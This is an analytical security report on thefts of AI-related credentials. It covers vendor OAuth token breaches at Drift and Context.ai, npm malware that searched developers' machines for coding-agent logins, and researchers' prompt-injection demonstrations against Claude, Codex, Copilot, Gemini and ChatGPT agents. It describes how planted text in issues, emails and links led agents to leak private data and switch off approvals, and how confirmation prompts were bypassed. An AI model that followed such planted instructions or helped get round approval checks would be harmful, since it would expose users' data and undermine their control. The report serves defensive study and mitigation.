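| Enter the vendor | Salesloft's GitHub account, by an unknown method | Probably a Context.ai employee's infected computer | For Drift, unknown; for Context.ai, replacing the stolen logins and ending open sessions |
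| Reach the tokens | Drift's AWS environment, probably with secrets copied earlier | Context.ai's AWS environment | Short-lived cloud credentials; separate, tightly restricted token storage |
| Use a token against a customer | Customers' Salesforce systems | Vercel's Google Workspace | For Drift, accepting the token only from the vendor's addresses; for Vercel, blocking the employee's grant |
| Go further inside | Hardly needed, as the token opened the records directly | The employee's Vercel account, then an internal environment | Narrower permissions; a fresh login for internal systems |
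| Collect more secrets | Text of support cases | Readable environment variables | Removing secrets from tickets; storing them so that nobody can read them back |

Most of these controls are educated guesses, but the Drift attack tested the address restriction. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access the Salesforce system of Okta, an identity services company that used Drift. The attempt failed because Okta accepted such connections only from listed addresses. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of addresses, so other customers could have set up the same rule.

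The restriction works because thieves usually replay tokens from their own machines. Most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and the others belong to rented cloud servers. But the attackers had also been inside Drift's AWS environment. If they had sent their requests from one of Drift's servers, the restriction would have let them through. Token binding would also fail if the attackers could use the vendor's private key on the vendor's server.

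Tighter control of employees' consent would probably have stopped the Vercel attack, but it would have done little to prevent the Drift one. Drift's customers had connected the product deliberately, and a review would presumably have approved it. An address restriction would be more useful against an attack like Drift's than one like Vercel's, because an IT department has to know about a connection before it can write a rule for it.

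Hudson Rock says it had the infected employee's credentials more than a month before the Vercel breach became public, and that revoking them in time would have stopped the attack at its first step. This claim promotes Hudson Rock's own product and assumes that the attacker got in through the infection. Revoking the credentials is still sound advice for any company that finds its staff in an infostealer log.

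Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in both cases. The attackers could use Drift's credential to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and export all its support cases. A chat agent that passes on new enquiries has little need to export years of correspondence. At Vercel, it's harder to say what would have contained the attacker after the Google account was compromised. Trend Micro notes that nobody has disclosed how the attacker got from that account into Vercel's systems. A fresh check with a security key might have stopped the attack if single sign-on opened the employee's Vercel account automatically, but it might not have if the attacker found a working credential in the employee's mail.

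Monitoring might have stopped the theft from Cloudflare, even though the export took only three minutes. The attackers first signed in from an unfamiliar address on August 12 and did not run the export until August 17. An alert on that first login would have given Cloudflare more than four days to disconnect Drift, while an alert on the export would probably have come too late.

Vercel has since changed the setting behind the last step. According to The Hacker News, it announced on April 20 that new environment variables would be sensitive by default. Developers could already mark variables as sensitive, but many people keep the default, especially when they add secrets one at a time. Existing variables still need attention, and Vercel warns that deleting a project does not make its stolen keys harmless. The owner has to replace each key at the service that issued it.

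### Was AI incidental?

Very little in either attack depended on AI. The Drift attackers did not need to trick the chat agent, and an ordinary contact form that sent enquiries to Salesforce could have needed a similar connection. Other software suppliers had very similar breaches. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how, from late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another business software vendor, and replayed them against its customers' Salesforce systems.

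A similar theft occurred in June 2026 at Klue, which sells market intelligence. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the attacker got in with an old but still active credential for an integration that Klue had tested and abandoned. The attacker then obtained customers' OAuth tokens and copied Salesforce data from several security companies, including Huntress and Tanium.

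The same people may have carried out several of these attacks. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue attacks to ShinyHunters. But in 2025 Larsen saw no compelling evidence that the group was behind the Drift attack, and Huntress linked the Klue breach to a new group called Icarus. Microsoft responded by adding tools that score the risk of any connected application, whether or not it uses AI, and look for unusual use of the application's permissions.

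Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, accepts that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique" but thinks AI agents make the problem worse, because agent platforms hold many OAuth grants with broad permissions and are often run by young companies with immature security. Context.ai fits this description. A scheduling program needs access to a calendar and perhaps a contact list, but a vendor whose agents are meant to handle any task cannot easily predict which permissions they will need, so it is tempted to ask for all of them. It also has to keep that access for as long as the agents may work unattended.

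Drift supports Blasco's argument less well. Its tokens reached many services, but a lot of sales software connects to many services. Blasco's view is also a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. A better test would compare which permissions AI tools and other applications hold in the same companies, and for how long. Rauch separately suggested that AI may have helped the attackers move so quickly through Vercel. Trend Micro is cautious about this because ordinary scripts can account for some of the speed.

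The objection is right about how the thefts worked, and a company that already controls its suppliers' access well does not need a special programme for AI vendors. The stronger reason to single out AI tools is that they can enter a company without being bought. Customers had bought Drift, Gainsight and Klue, so a supplier list based on purchase records would include them. At Vercel, such a list would not have included Context.ai, which would have appeared only in Google Workspace's list of connected applications.

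## Malicious packages that search developers' machines for AI credentials, August 2025 to June 2026

Salesloft and Context.ai kept their customers' tokens in a vendor's database. Many other AI credentials are stored on developers' computers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers went after these by hiding malware in packages, the bundles of ready-made code that developers install every day. Developers get most JavaScript packages from a public registry called npm. A program may depend on hundreds of packages, including many that its author never chose but that other packages need. An attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's code is called a supply-chain attack.

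### What a coding agent leaves on a computer

A coding agent reads, writes and runs code, often on the developer's machine. Suppose Petra installs one to improve her complaint-sorting script. She signs in once through her browser, and the agent saves the resulting tokens so she does not have to sign in every morning. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, saves them in an unencrypted file, which OpenAI tells users to treat like a password, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* (2026).

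If Petra adds connectors, the agent needs a settings file that lists the MCP servers it may use. These files often also contain the servers' keys, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that setup guides for MCP servers often recommend putting credentials directly in the file. Khare's *Attackers are now targeting your AI coding tool* adds that an agent's files can hold its session history and a list of the tools its user has approved. A thief who reads them learns what Petra has been working on and which services her agent can reach.

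The agent also uses credentials that were already on the machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists GitHub tokens, cloud logins, npm tokens and SSH keys for logging in to remote servers.

Desktop operating systems mostly control access to files by user account, not by program. The token file belongs to Petra, so her agent can read it, and so can nearly any other program she starts. Many packages include an install script that runs automatically under her account, so one malicious package can read the file without her administrator password. Infostealers can read the same files, but a malicious package can also steal from careful people who would never open a suspicious attachment.

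### The Nx packages of August 2025

In late August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with millions of weekly downloads. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the attack to a flaw in an automated job that GitHub ran for the Nx project. The attacker used the flaw to obtain an npm publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of a package.

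The malware collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens from each machine. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name, and posted the stolen data there. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data, but anyone else who noticed the repositories could download it.

GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. Later accounts, including Ganesan's, describe this as 1,079 machines, but the repository and machine counts differ slightly because some people ran the malicious package more than once and ended up with several repositories. GitGuardian's sample was also incomplete; Wiz puts the number of users with leaked secrets at more than 1,700.

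The attack was new because it used the victims' own AI tools. The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with approval steps switched off. It prompted the tool, in plain English, to list files that might contain something valuable, then tried to upload them. Wiz found three versions of this prompt in different releases of the package. One presented the search as an authorised security test, and that wording led to refusals.

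The AI search mostly failed. GitGuardian counted 366 systems where the malware had tried to use an AI tool, and only 95 of them, or 26%, produced the list. GitGuardian suggested that many of the tools had refused. Wiz, which put the rate of successful theft at under a quarter, found more ordinary reasons as well:

- Claude refused in almost a quarter of its sessions.
- Default settings that keep Gemini inside its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its sessions.
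- Some tools had no credit left, or their logins did not work.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and sent back 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files from the AI search, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The simple code that read tokens from known places collected over 2,000. This comparison applies to the models of August 2025, and a current agent would probably search far more competently if it complied with the request.

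GitHub removed the public repositories within about a day, but this did not cancel the tokens inside them. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the removal, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which reduced the share that still worked to about 5%.

By then the attackers had used some of the tokens to make their owners' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories containing 82,901 secrets, about 35 for each one stolen in the first round. Of these newly exposed secrets, 11,168 were valid. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and neither company explains the difference.

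Many employers did not know about the attack, because the malware often left its traces in employees' personal GitHub accounts, outside the company's logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and most had not heard about it before.

### Shai-Hulud and the Bitwarden package

The attacker who compromised Nx had to break into one project and publish the malicious versions. The Shai-Hulud worm, which Ganesan dates to 2025 and 2026, automated this process. It stole npm and GitHub tokens from a developer's machine, then used the npm tokens to add itself to packages that developer maintained. Anyone who installed one of those packages could pass the worm on. Ganesan attributes its spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

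Coding agents often use the same tokens that Shai-Hulud searched for, so it could affect AI tools without looking for anything specific to AI. The malware in a later attack on Bitwarden, a password manager, did look specifically for AI credentials.

On April 22, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program on npm. It was available for 93 minutes, from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to Bitwarden (2026). The program worked normally while the malware ran in the background.

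Likhith (2026), in *Bitwarden CLI Hijacked on npm*, written for the security company StepSecurity, says that the attacker took over a Bitwarden engineer's GitHub account and rewrote the automated job that publishes the program. Sophos, another security company, instead describes a compromised GitHub Action, a reusable component of such jobs. These may be different parts of the same attack. In its short statement, Bitwarden only links the attack to a wider one on Checkmarx, which makes security tools for developers. Sophos found that the compromised Checkmarx tools also searched for the settings files of Claude and other AI tools.

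The Bitwarden malware collected the usual GitHub, npm and cloud credentials, and also carried a list of coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Kiro, Codex and Aider. *TeamPCP Campaign Spreads to npm via a Hijacked Bitwarden CLI* (Palas, 2026) confirms from the unscrambled code that the malware searched for Claude's and Kiro's settings files, including those that list MCP servers. Likhith gives only the program names for Codex and Aider, so it is less clear what the malware would have taken from them.

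Likhith called this the first npm attack StepSecurity had analysed that listed these tools by name. But GitGuardian had already reported in 2025 that the Nx attackers were looking for AI tools' settings files and login tokens. The Bitwarden malware made those files a routine part of its search, alongside cloud keys.

If the malware found a working GitHub token, it used the token to add automated jobs to every repository it could change. The jobs extracted more secrets from those repositories. A developer who installed the program at home could therefore expose an employer's cloud keys that had never been on the home computer.

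The damage was apparently small. A user on Bitwarden's forum put the number of downloads at 334, some possibly automated, and Bitwarden found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' stored passwords. The attackers' identity is less certain than some reports suggest. Palas's title connects the attack with a group called TeamPCP. The malware contained the phrase "Shai-Hulud: The Third Coming", but Palas warns that this does not prove a link between TeamPCP and the earlier worm.

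### From one installation to GitHub's internal code

In May 2026, a single installation led, in four steps, to the theft of GitHub's own source code. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, gives the Nx project's account of the first three:

1. On May 11, attackers used a flaw in the automated publishing of TanStack, a popular set of web development packages, to release 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.
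2. A contributor to Nx installed one of them when it was 77 minutes old. Within 74 seconds, the malware was using the contributor's GitHub login.
3. On May 18, an attacker used the contributor's access to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.
4. A GitHub employee's computer ran a poisoned VS Code extension, and the attacker copied GitHub's internal repositories.

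The contributor's project had a setting to block the installation of any package less than seven days old, but its version of the package manager was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it without warning.

The attacker used the stolen login in Nx's repositories for five days, leaving signs such as deleted job records in the project's logs, which nobody at Nx was watching. Nx discovered the problem on May 18 only because a maintainer happened to read an unexpected email from Microsoft's extension store, which automatically notifies publishers after each release.

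Nx removed the extension from Microsoft's store about 17 minutes after the upload, and from a second store, Open VSX, after 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. One user can cause several activations by reopening the editor, but Nx thinks the number of victims may be much higher than 28. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, points out in its alert *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) that VS Code installs updates automatically, so people who already had the extension could receive the malicious version without doing anything.

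Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, found that the malware looked for Claude Code's settings as well as GitHub, npm, cloud and 1Password credentials. Kurmi wrote on the day of the attack that it had not affected Open VSX, but Hsu later corrected this.

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that a poisoned extension compromised an employee's device, but does not name the extension. Both CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identify it as Nx Console. The figure of about 3,800 repositories came from the attacker. GitHub called it only "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far, but the Canadian alert and many news reports present it as confirmed.

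GitHub said it had no evidence that the theft affected customers' repositories, though some of its internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. It replaced its most important secrets first, within about a day. A week later it replaced the key used to sign updates to Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines.

GitHub has not said which credential let the attacker copy the repositories, and nothing it has published suggests it was an AI credential. Kurmi's analysis, like those of the Bitwarden malware, describes what the code searched for, not what it found on any particular computer. The case is better evidence of how much an attacker can reach from one developer's machine than of a trade in stolen AI logins.

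The TanStack packages also affected other companies, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). In September, the security company CrowdSec said that someone had copied about 170 of its private repositories using a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack. The attacker got in through a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

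Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* that Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories in June after attackers infected them with malware, and that someone had failed to change credentials that were already compromised.

### The Codex tool that copied its users' logins

The earlier attackers had tampered with other people's software, but codexui-android, which also contained malicious code, seems to have been under its author's control all along. The package gave users a web page for operating Codex remotely. It worked as advertised and had about 29,000 downloads a week.

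For about a month, the package also read the file where Codex stores its login and sent the contents to an outside server every time the package ran. The security company Aikido discovered this, and The Next Web reported it in June 2026. The stolen data included access tokens, refresh tokens and account identifiers. According to Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen, the refresh token does not expire, so a thief could impersonate the developer until somebody revoked it.

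The malicious lines were only in the version on npm, which does not require a package to match its code on GitHub, so checking the project's GitHub code would not have revealed them. The server's address resembled that of Sentry, a legitimate service to which many programs report errors, so the traffic would not have looked unusual either.

Two Android apps from a developer called BrutalStrike, with more than 60,000 downloads between them, ran the same package. They fetched its newest version automatically, so they began sending out logins as soon as the malicious version appeared. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because weekly downloads include automated downloads and repeat installations, and many people who tried the apps may never have signed in to Codex.

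The package's author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then changed the reply to say that an internal investigation was under way. The author also said that no credentials had gone to third parties, but did not explain why the package needed them. The author's X profile listed the domain that had received the tokens. That domain was registered two days after the first version of the package came out. This suggests that the author was involved, although a thief who had taken over the author's accounts could have arranged some of it.

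Codexui-android was built to steal only the login to an AI agent, whereas the Nx and Bitwarden malware took whatever it could find and then sorted out what was useful. The attacker behind codexui-android targeted people who were certain to have a Codex login, because the package was of no use to anyone else.

### How common fixed keys are

Malware of this kind is useful to attackers only if developers' machines contain credentials worth copying. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials to sign in to the service behind them. Some 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. If all three percentages refer to the full set, the figures leave out how about a quarter of the servers sign in.

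The study counted servers, not users, so a weekend project has the same weight as a connector that thousands of companies run. Large vendors that host their own connectors are more likely to use OAuth, and a sample of open-source code will include few of those connectors. The study is good evidence of how developers write MCP servers, but it probably overstates the share of everyday connections that depend on a fixed key.

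GitGuardian instead measured accidental leaks. It scanned public GitHub repositories and found 28.65 million new secrets from 2025. Leaks of keys for AI services rose by 81% in a year to 1,275,105, or about 4% of the total. Part of the increase must come from the growth in AI use, as with the stolen ChatGPT passwords of 2023.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP settings files, of which 2,117, just under 9%, were still valid. Google API keys were the most common valid type, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%. A database login can be more useful to a thief than a model key because it may give direct access to customer records.

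Most settings files never reach a public repository. The Nx and Bitwarden malware looked for files on private machines, where keys are more likely to be current because somebody is using them. GitGuardian's figure of 9% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the keys on Petra's laptop would work. GitGuardian also found that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that about 28% of leaks start outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira.

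### What a keychain protects

A system keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system manages, such as Keychain on a Mac. If Petra's agent kept its tokens there, malware that only copies files would get nothing it could use. Codexui-android read a plain file, so it would have needed a different method. A keychain also keeps Petra from accidentally publishing a token when she uploads her settings folder to GitHub, because the token isn't in the folder.

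But the keychain has to release the token whenever the agent needs it, and it is normally unlocked while Petra is working. Malware running under her account may be able to request the token the same way. Some keychains block direct requests by releasing an entry only to the program that saved it, but the malware may still be able to run that program and have it print the token. Hsu describes this method for GitHub's command-line tool, and also describes reading the token from the running program's memory. Nx has not established which method the malware used on its contributor's machine.

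Hsu recommends keeping the token in a password manager that supplies it only while a command runs. Nx already had this practice but did not enforce it, and the contributor had not set it up. The practice improves security because the token is no longer on the machine all day. However, the Nx Console malware could also read from 1Password if the user had an open command-line session, so a developer who unlocks the password manager in the morning and leaves it open still leaves the token within reach.

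Ganesan ranks a keychain without dedicated hardware only one step above keys protected only by software. A security chip is stronger because a thief cannot copy the private key off it, but malware on the same machine could still try to have the chip sign requests. Ganesan proposes a separate program, not yet built, that would sign only for agents it had started and would ask a person to approve risky actions.

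### Publishing without a stored token

Unlike keychains, which protect the person who installs a package, trusted publishing is meant to protect the package itself. It removes the long-lived npm token, the kind that attackers stole from Nx in 2025 and that Shai-Hulud used to spread. The maintainer tells npm which repository and automated job may publish the package. When the job runs, GitHub confirms its identity to npm, which gives it a temporary token, so the maintainer's laptop no longer holds a publishing token that a worm could steal.

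The attacker then has to control the publishing job, as the Bitwarden and TanStack attackers both did. At Bitwarden, the attacker used the engineer's account to create a branch (a separate copy of the code) with an altered publishing job. At the time, npm could not limit publishing to a particular branch, so it accepted the release. Likhith calls this the first confirmed case of an attacker publishing a malicious package through npm's trusted publishing.

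The TanStack packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The records were accurate because TanStack's own system had built the packages. Provenance would expose a package built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token, but it cannot show that an attacker has interfered with the official build. Kurmi found that the Nx Console malware was also equipped to produce valid provenance for packages it poisoned.

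Likhith says that a required approval would have stopped the Bitwarden release. Nx now requires approval for Nx Console releases from someone other than the person who started the release. Approval would work less well against an attack like the one on TanStack, because a maintainer might approve a release they were expecting without knowing that somebody had tampered with the build. It would not have stopped codexui-android if its author was responsible, because the author would have approved the release.

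CISA also advises developers to wait at least three hours before installing a new package, so that others have time to spot a problem. That would have been long enough to avoid the Bitwarden package, which was gone after 93 minutes, and it would have stopped the Nx contributor from installing a package that was 77 minutes old. But the public warning about TanStack came nearly five hours after the packages appeared, so a developer who waited exactly three hours could still have installed one if npm had not yet removed it.

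The seven-day rule in the contributor's project would have been much safer if it had worked. But a seven-day wait would not have helped against codexui-android, which went undetected for about a month. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company that adopts the rule needs a way to let urgent updates through.

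## Attacks that misuse an agent's valid session, 2025 to August 2026

A malicious package copies a developer's credentials so that the attacker can use them from another machine. The attacker may not need a copy if an agent is already signed in. An agent that reads text outsiders can write, such as email or public comments, may follow instructions in that text using its own access. Six demonstrations by researchers, published between May 2025 and August 2026, show how attackers could exploit an agent's access in this and related ways. The published accounts mention no criminal use of any of them.

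### The confused deputy

Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority has tricked it into acting for them. Browsers had the same problem long before AI agents. Embrace The Red's 2023 blog post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a cross-site request forgery attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser change the firewall settings on a local router. The router accepts the request because it comes from a browser on its own network. The post warns that plugins, early add-ons that connected ChatGPT to other services, could make it a confused deputy too.

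Attackers can misdirect agents more easily than browsers because agents take instructions in ordinary language. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that a model cannot distinguish planted instructions from the content it is meant to work on.

When a planted instruction makes Petra's assistant email a specification to a stranger, the request passes every check the mail service makes, but the service cannot check whether Petra wanted to send the message.

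### How planted text leads to a misused session or a stolen token

Most prompt injection attacks on agents follow the same course:

1. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as an email, a web page or a bug report.
2. A user or an automated job gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading that text.
3. The agent treats the text as an instruction and uses one of its tools.
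4. The result leaves by a route the attacker can see, such as an outgoing email, a public comment or a shared file.

The attacker's gain depends on the agent's tools. Petra's assistant works through connectors, and the vendor's servers attach the tokens to its requests. Planted text can make the assistant misuse her session, but the assistant cannot reveal a token it never receives. A coding agent that runs commands on a machine where keys are stored may be able to print a key. The attacker can then use that key from elsewhere, without the agent.

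If an attacker misuses the assistant's session, Petra's employer has to disconnect the assistant, find the planted text and undo whatever the assistant did. If the attacker steals the credential, the employer also has to revoke it, because the stolen copy will still work after the assistant is disconnected.

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) of the identity company Okta tested how well agents keep secrets. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on different models. In one test, they asked an agent to complete an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The form asked for an email address, and the agent also entered its passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens. The agent ran on a small model whose makers had deliberately left out the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models.

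In a more worrying test, Kirk and Daly eventually got an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a screenshot that showed an OAuth token. They assumed that the user had given the agent full access to a computer, and that an attacker had taken over the chat account used to control the agent. These assumptions favour the attacker, but people do set up agents this way so they can control their computers from their phones.

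### The GitHub connector, May 2025

Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Many developers also have private repositories, and an AI tool connected to their account may be able to access both kinds.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on the official connector between GitHub and AI tools. The company set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. It planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository and asked Claude 4 Opus, in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public one. Anyone could then see the name of a private project, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

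By default, the application asks the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its connector, because the connector had worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. It also suggested a rule, which its own product can enforce, that an agent may use only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the demonstration, because an agent that had opened the game's issues could not then have opened a private repository. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as changing shared code and the program that depends on it.

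### The Codex branch name, reported in December 2025

When a developer gives OpenAI's Codex a task, the agent works in a container, an isolated workspace on a server. The container copies the repository from GitHub using a short-lived OAuth token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The task request also names a branch of the code.

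Researchers at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found that Codex passed the branch name to the container's command line without checking it. Anyone who could put commands in the name could run them inside the container and collect the token, without having to persuade the model to do anything. This is an old kind of software flaw called command injection.

*The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that an attacker needed write access to the repository. That rules out most strangers, but people from several companies may work in one repository, and each person's token might give access to code that the attacker could not otherwise reach. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack so that it could compromise several users of the same repository. They also disguised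 the commands so that the Codex interface did not show them.

The token's short life made the attack harder but did not prevent it, because a script can use a stolen token almost immediately. OpenAI fixed the flaw before BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026. According to TechRadar's *Not just development tools*, OpenAI now checks input more strictly, stops the command line from treating such text as commands, and has tightened its control of tokens.

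### Comment and Control

Some software teams have an agent review every proposed change. GitHub can start the agent automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue. The job that runs the agent usually has access to an API key for the model and may have access to other secrets, while the agent reads whatever the contributor wrote.

Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked three such agents and called the method "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the results and the vendors' responses:

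| Agent | Where the researchers planted text | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The agent ran commands and revealed credentials in its findings or log | Rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The researchers obtained a full API key | Paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
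| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment that was invisible on the page | The agent got past a filter meant to hide secrets and a network firewall | Paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The attacks on Claude and Gemini needed no action from the victim, because GitHub started the agents automatically. For Copilot, someone had to assign the issue to the agent.

GitHub's settings affect how serious this is. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outside copies of a repository. Keeping this default would have made a project much safer from a stranger's pull request, but it doesn't cover issues, and the attack on Gemini used one. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* rated the overall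 severity as medium and listed no known criminal use.

Guan considered the fixes too narrow. Google added warnings but left Gemini with the same tools. Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs but did not limit the agent to the tools a security review needs. Guan expected a modified attack to work against Claude but had not fully tested this after the fix.

### AgentForger, June 2026

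Employees build OpenAI's Workspace Agents by describing what they want in a chat. The agents can use connectors to mail, files and workplace chat, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, found that an attacker could use a single link to have one built.

The link led to the real ChatGPT website and contained instructions for the agent builder. If an employee clicked it, the builder carried out those instructions immediately, without confirmation. The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have at least one connector set up. Because the employee had approved those connectors earlier, no new consent page appeared.

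In the demonstration, the builder created an agent, attached the victim's connectors and deployed it. The builder also switched off the approvals that should have stopped the agent from sending mail by itself. The agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for instructions from the attacker, carried them out and mailed back the results. It kept running after the victim closed the page.

Lee (2026), in *AgentForger*, reports a follow-up demonstration in which such an agent mapped the organisation, collected documents about mergers and searched Slack for login details. The agent also impersonated the victim in a hypothetical request for a $242,500 transfer.

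Zenity Labs traced the attack to two mistakes in the builder, which lacked protection against cross-site request forgery and let the instructions that created an agent also turn off that agent's approvals. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, OpenAI received the report on June 4 and fixed the flaw on June 8 by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The article found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made it public on July 23.

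### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model read and operate web pages in the user's own browser, including any site where the user is signed in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, doubted such products from the start. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated a prediction that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed", but credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Two findings in 2026 supported these doubts, though for different reasons.

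#### ClaudeBleed

The security company LayerX found that Claude's browser extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, without checking who had put the script there. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore run a script on the site and command Claude. The victim first had to install the malicious extension, but might have had no reason to distrust it.

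In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, copied code from a private GitHub repository, and sent email. The researchers automated the responses to Claude's requests for confirmation. When Claude still refused an action, they changed the labels on the page so the action looked harmless.

LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied that it already knew about it and would remove the part of the extension that accepted the commands. But the May 6 update left that part in place and added approval requests, which LayerX soon bypassed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explained in July that an Anthropic patch had changed which requests a script could make, but not who could make them. Manifold Security said that its own bypass still worked eight releases later.

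Malwarebytes advised users to turn off the setting that lets Claude act without asking. This helps, but LayerX had found that in the May version an attacker could open a separate Claude session that behaved as if the setting were on. Removing untrusted extensions protects users better. A full fix has to come from Anthropic. LayerX recommended that Anthropic's extension verify the sender of each command and tie each approval to one specific action.

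#### Zenity's email attack

The other finding, from Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, was an attack that needed only an email. The email looked like an invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions. When the test user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude followed the instructions and ran the researchers' code in the browser, which copied the inbox and sent it to them. Claude then produced the summary, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

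The researchers also used the inbox to get into other accounts. They requested login codes or password resets for the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts, and their code in the browser read the emails as they arrived. Access to the Claude account included its past conversations and all its connectors. Misusing one session therefore gave the attacker new sessions that would work from any machine.

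In another test, the code shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker. The files would stay shared with the attacker's account even if the victim changed the password or ended every session. This step required the victim to approve a plan that included access to Drive, although reports call the research "zero-click". The plan looked reasonable, and many users would probably have approved it.

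SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covers related tests on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final button in a purchase, so the planted instructions had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. Blocking an action in one agent may achieve little if that agent can ask another to perform it.

Zenity Labs reported the Claude findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative", meaning it did not consider the finding a flaw to fix, and said the second was ineligible for its vulnerability programme. Anthropic had warned about prompt injection when it launched the extension, so it may have seen the reports as examples of a known risk. The attacks still worked when Zenity published them in August 2026.

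### What the lack of criminal cases means

Criminals have steered victims' AI agents at least once, in the Nx attack of August 2025. But the malware used in that attack was already running on the victims' computers, and it gave the agents direct commands instead of planting text for them to find.

No attacks on these six flaws are known, but that is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI fixed two of them before the public heard about them, which left criminals little time. Attacks on the other four would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the logs would show an ordinary action by the agent or its user. An investigator would have to find the planted text and compare it with the agent's history, if both still existed.

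### Better identities or stricter separation

These cases started a dispute about what companies should fix first. Identity companies argue that agents need their own identities, with limited permissions that someone can monitor and withdraw. Willison, Guan and others put more weight on isolation, which means keeping text written by strangers away from powerful tools and secrets.

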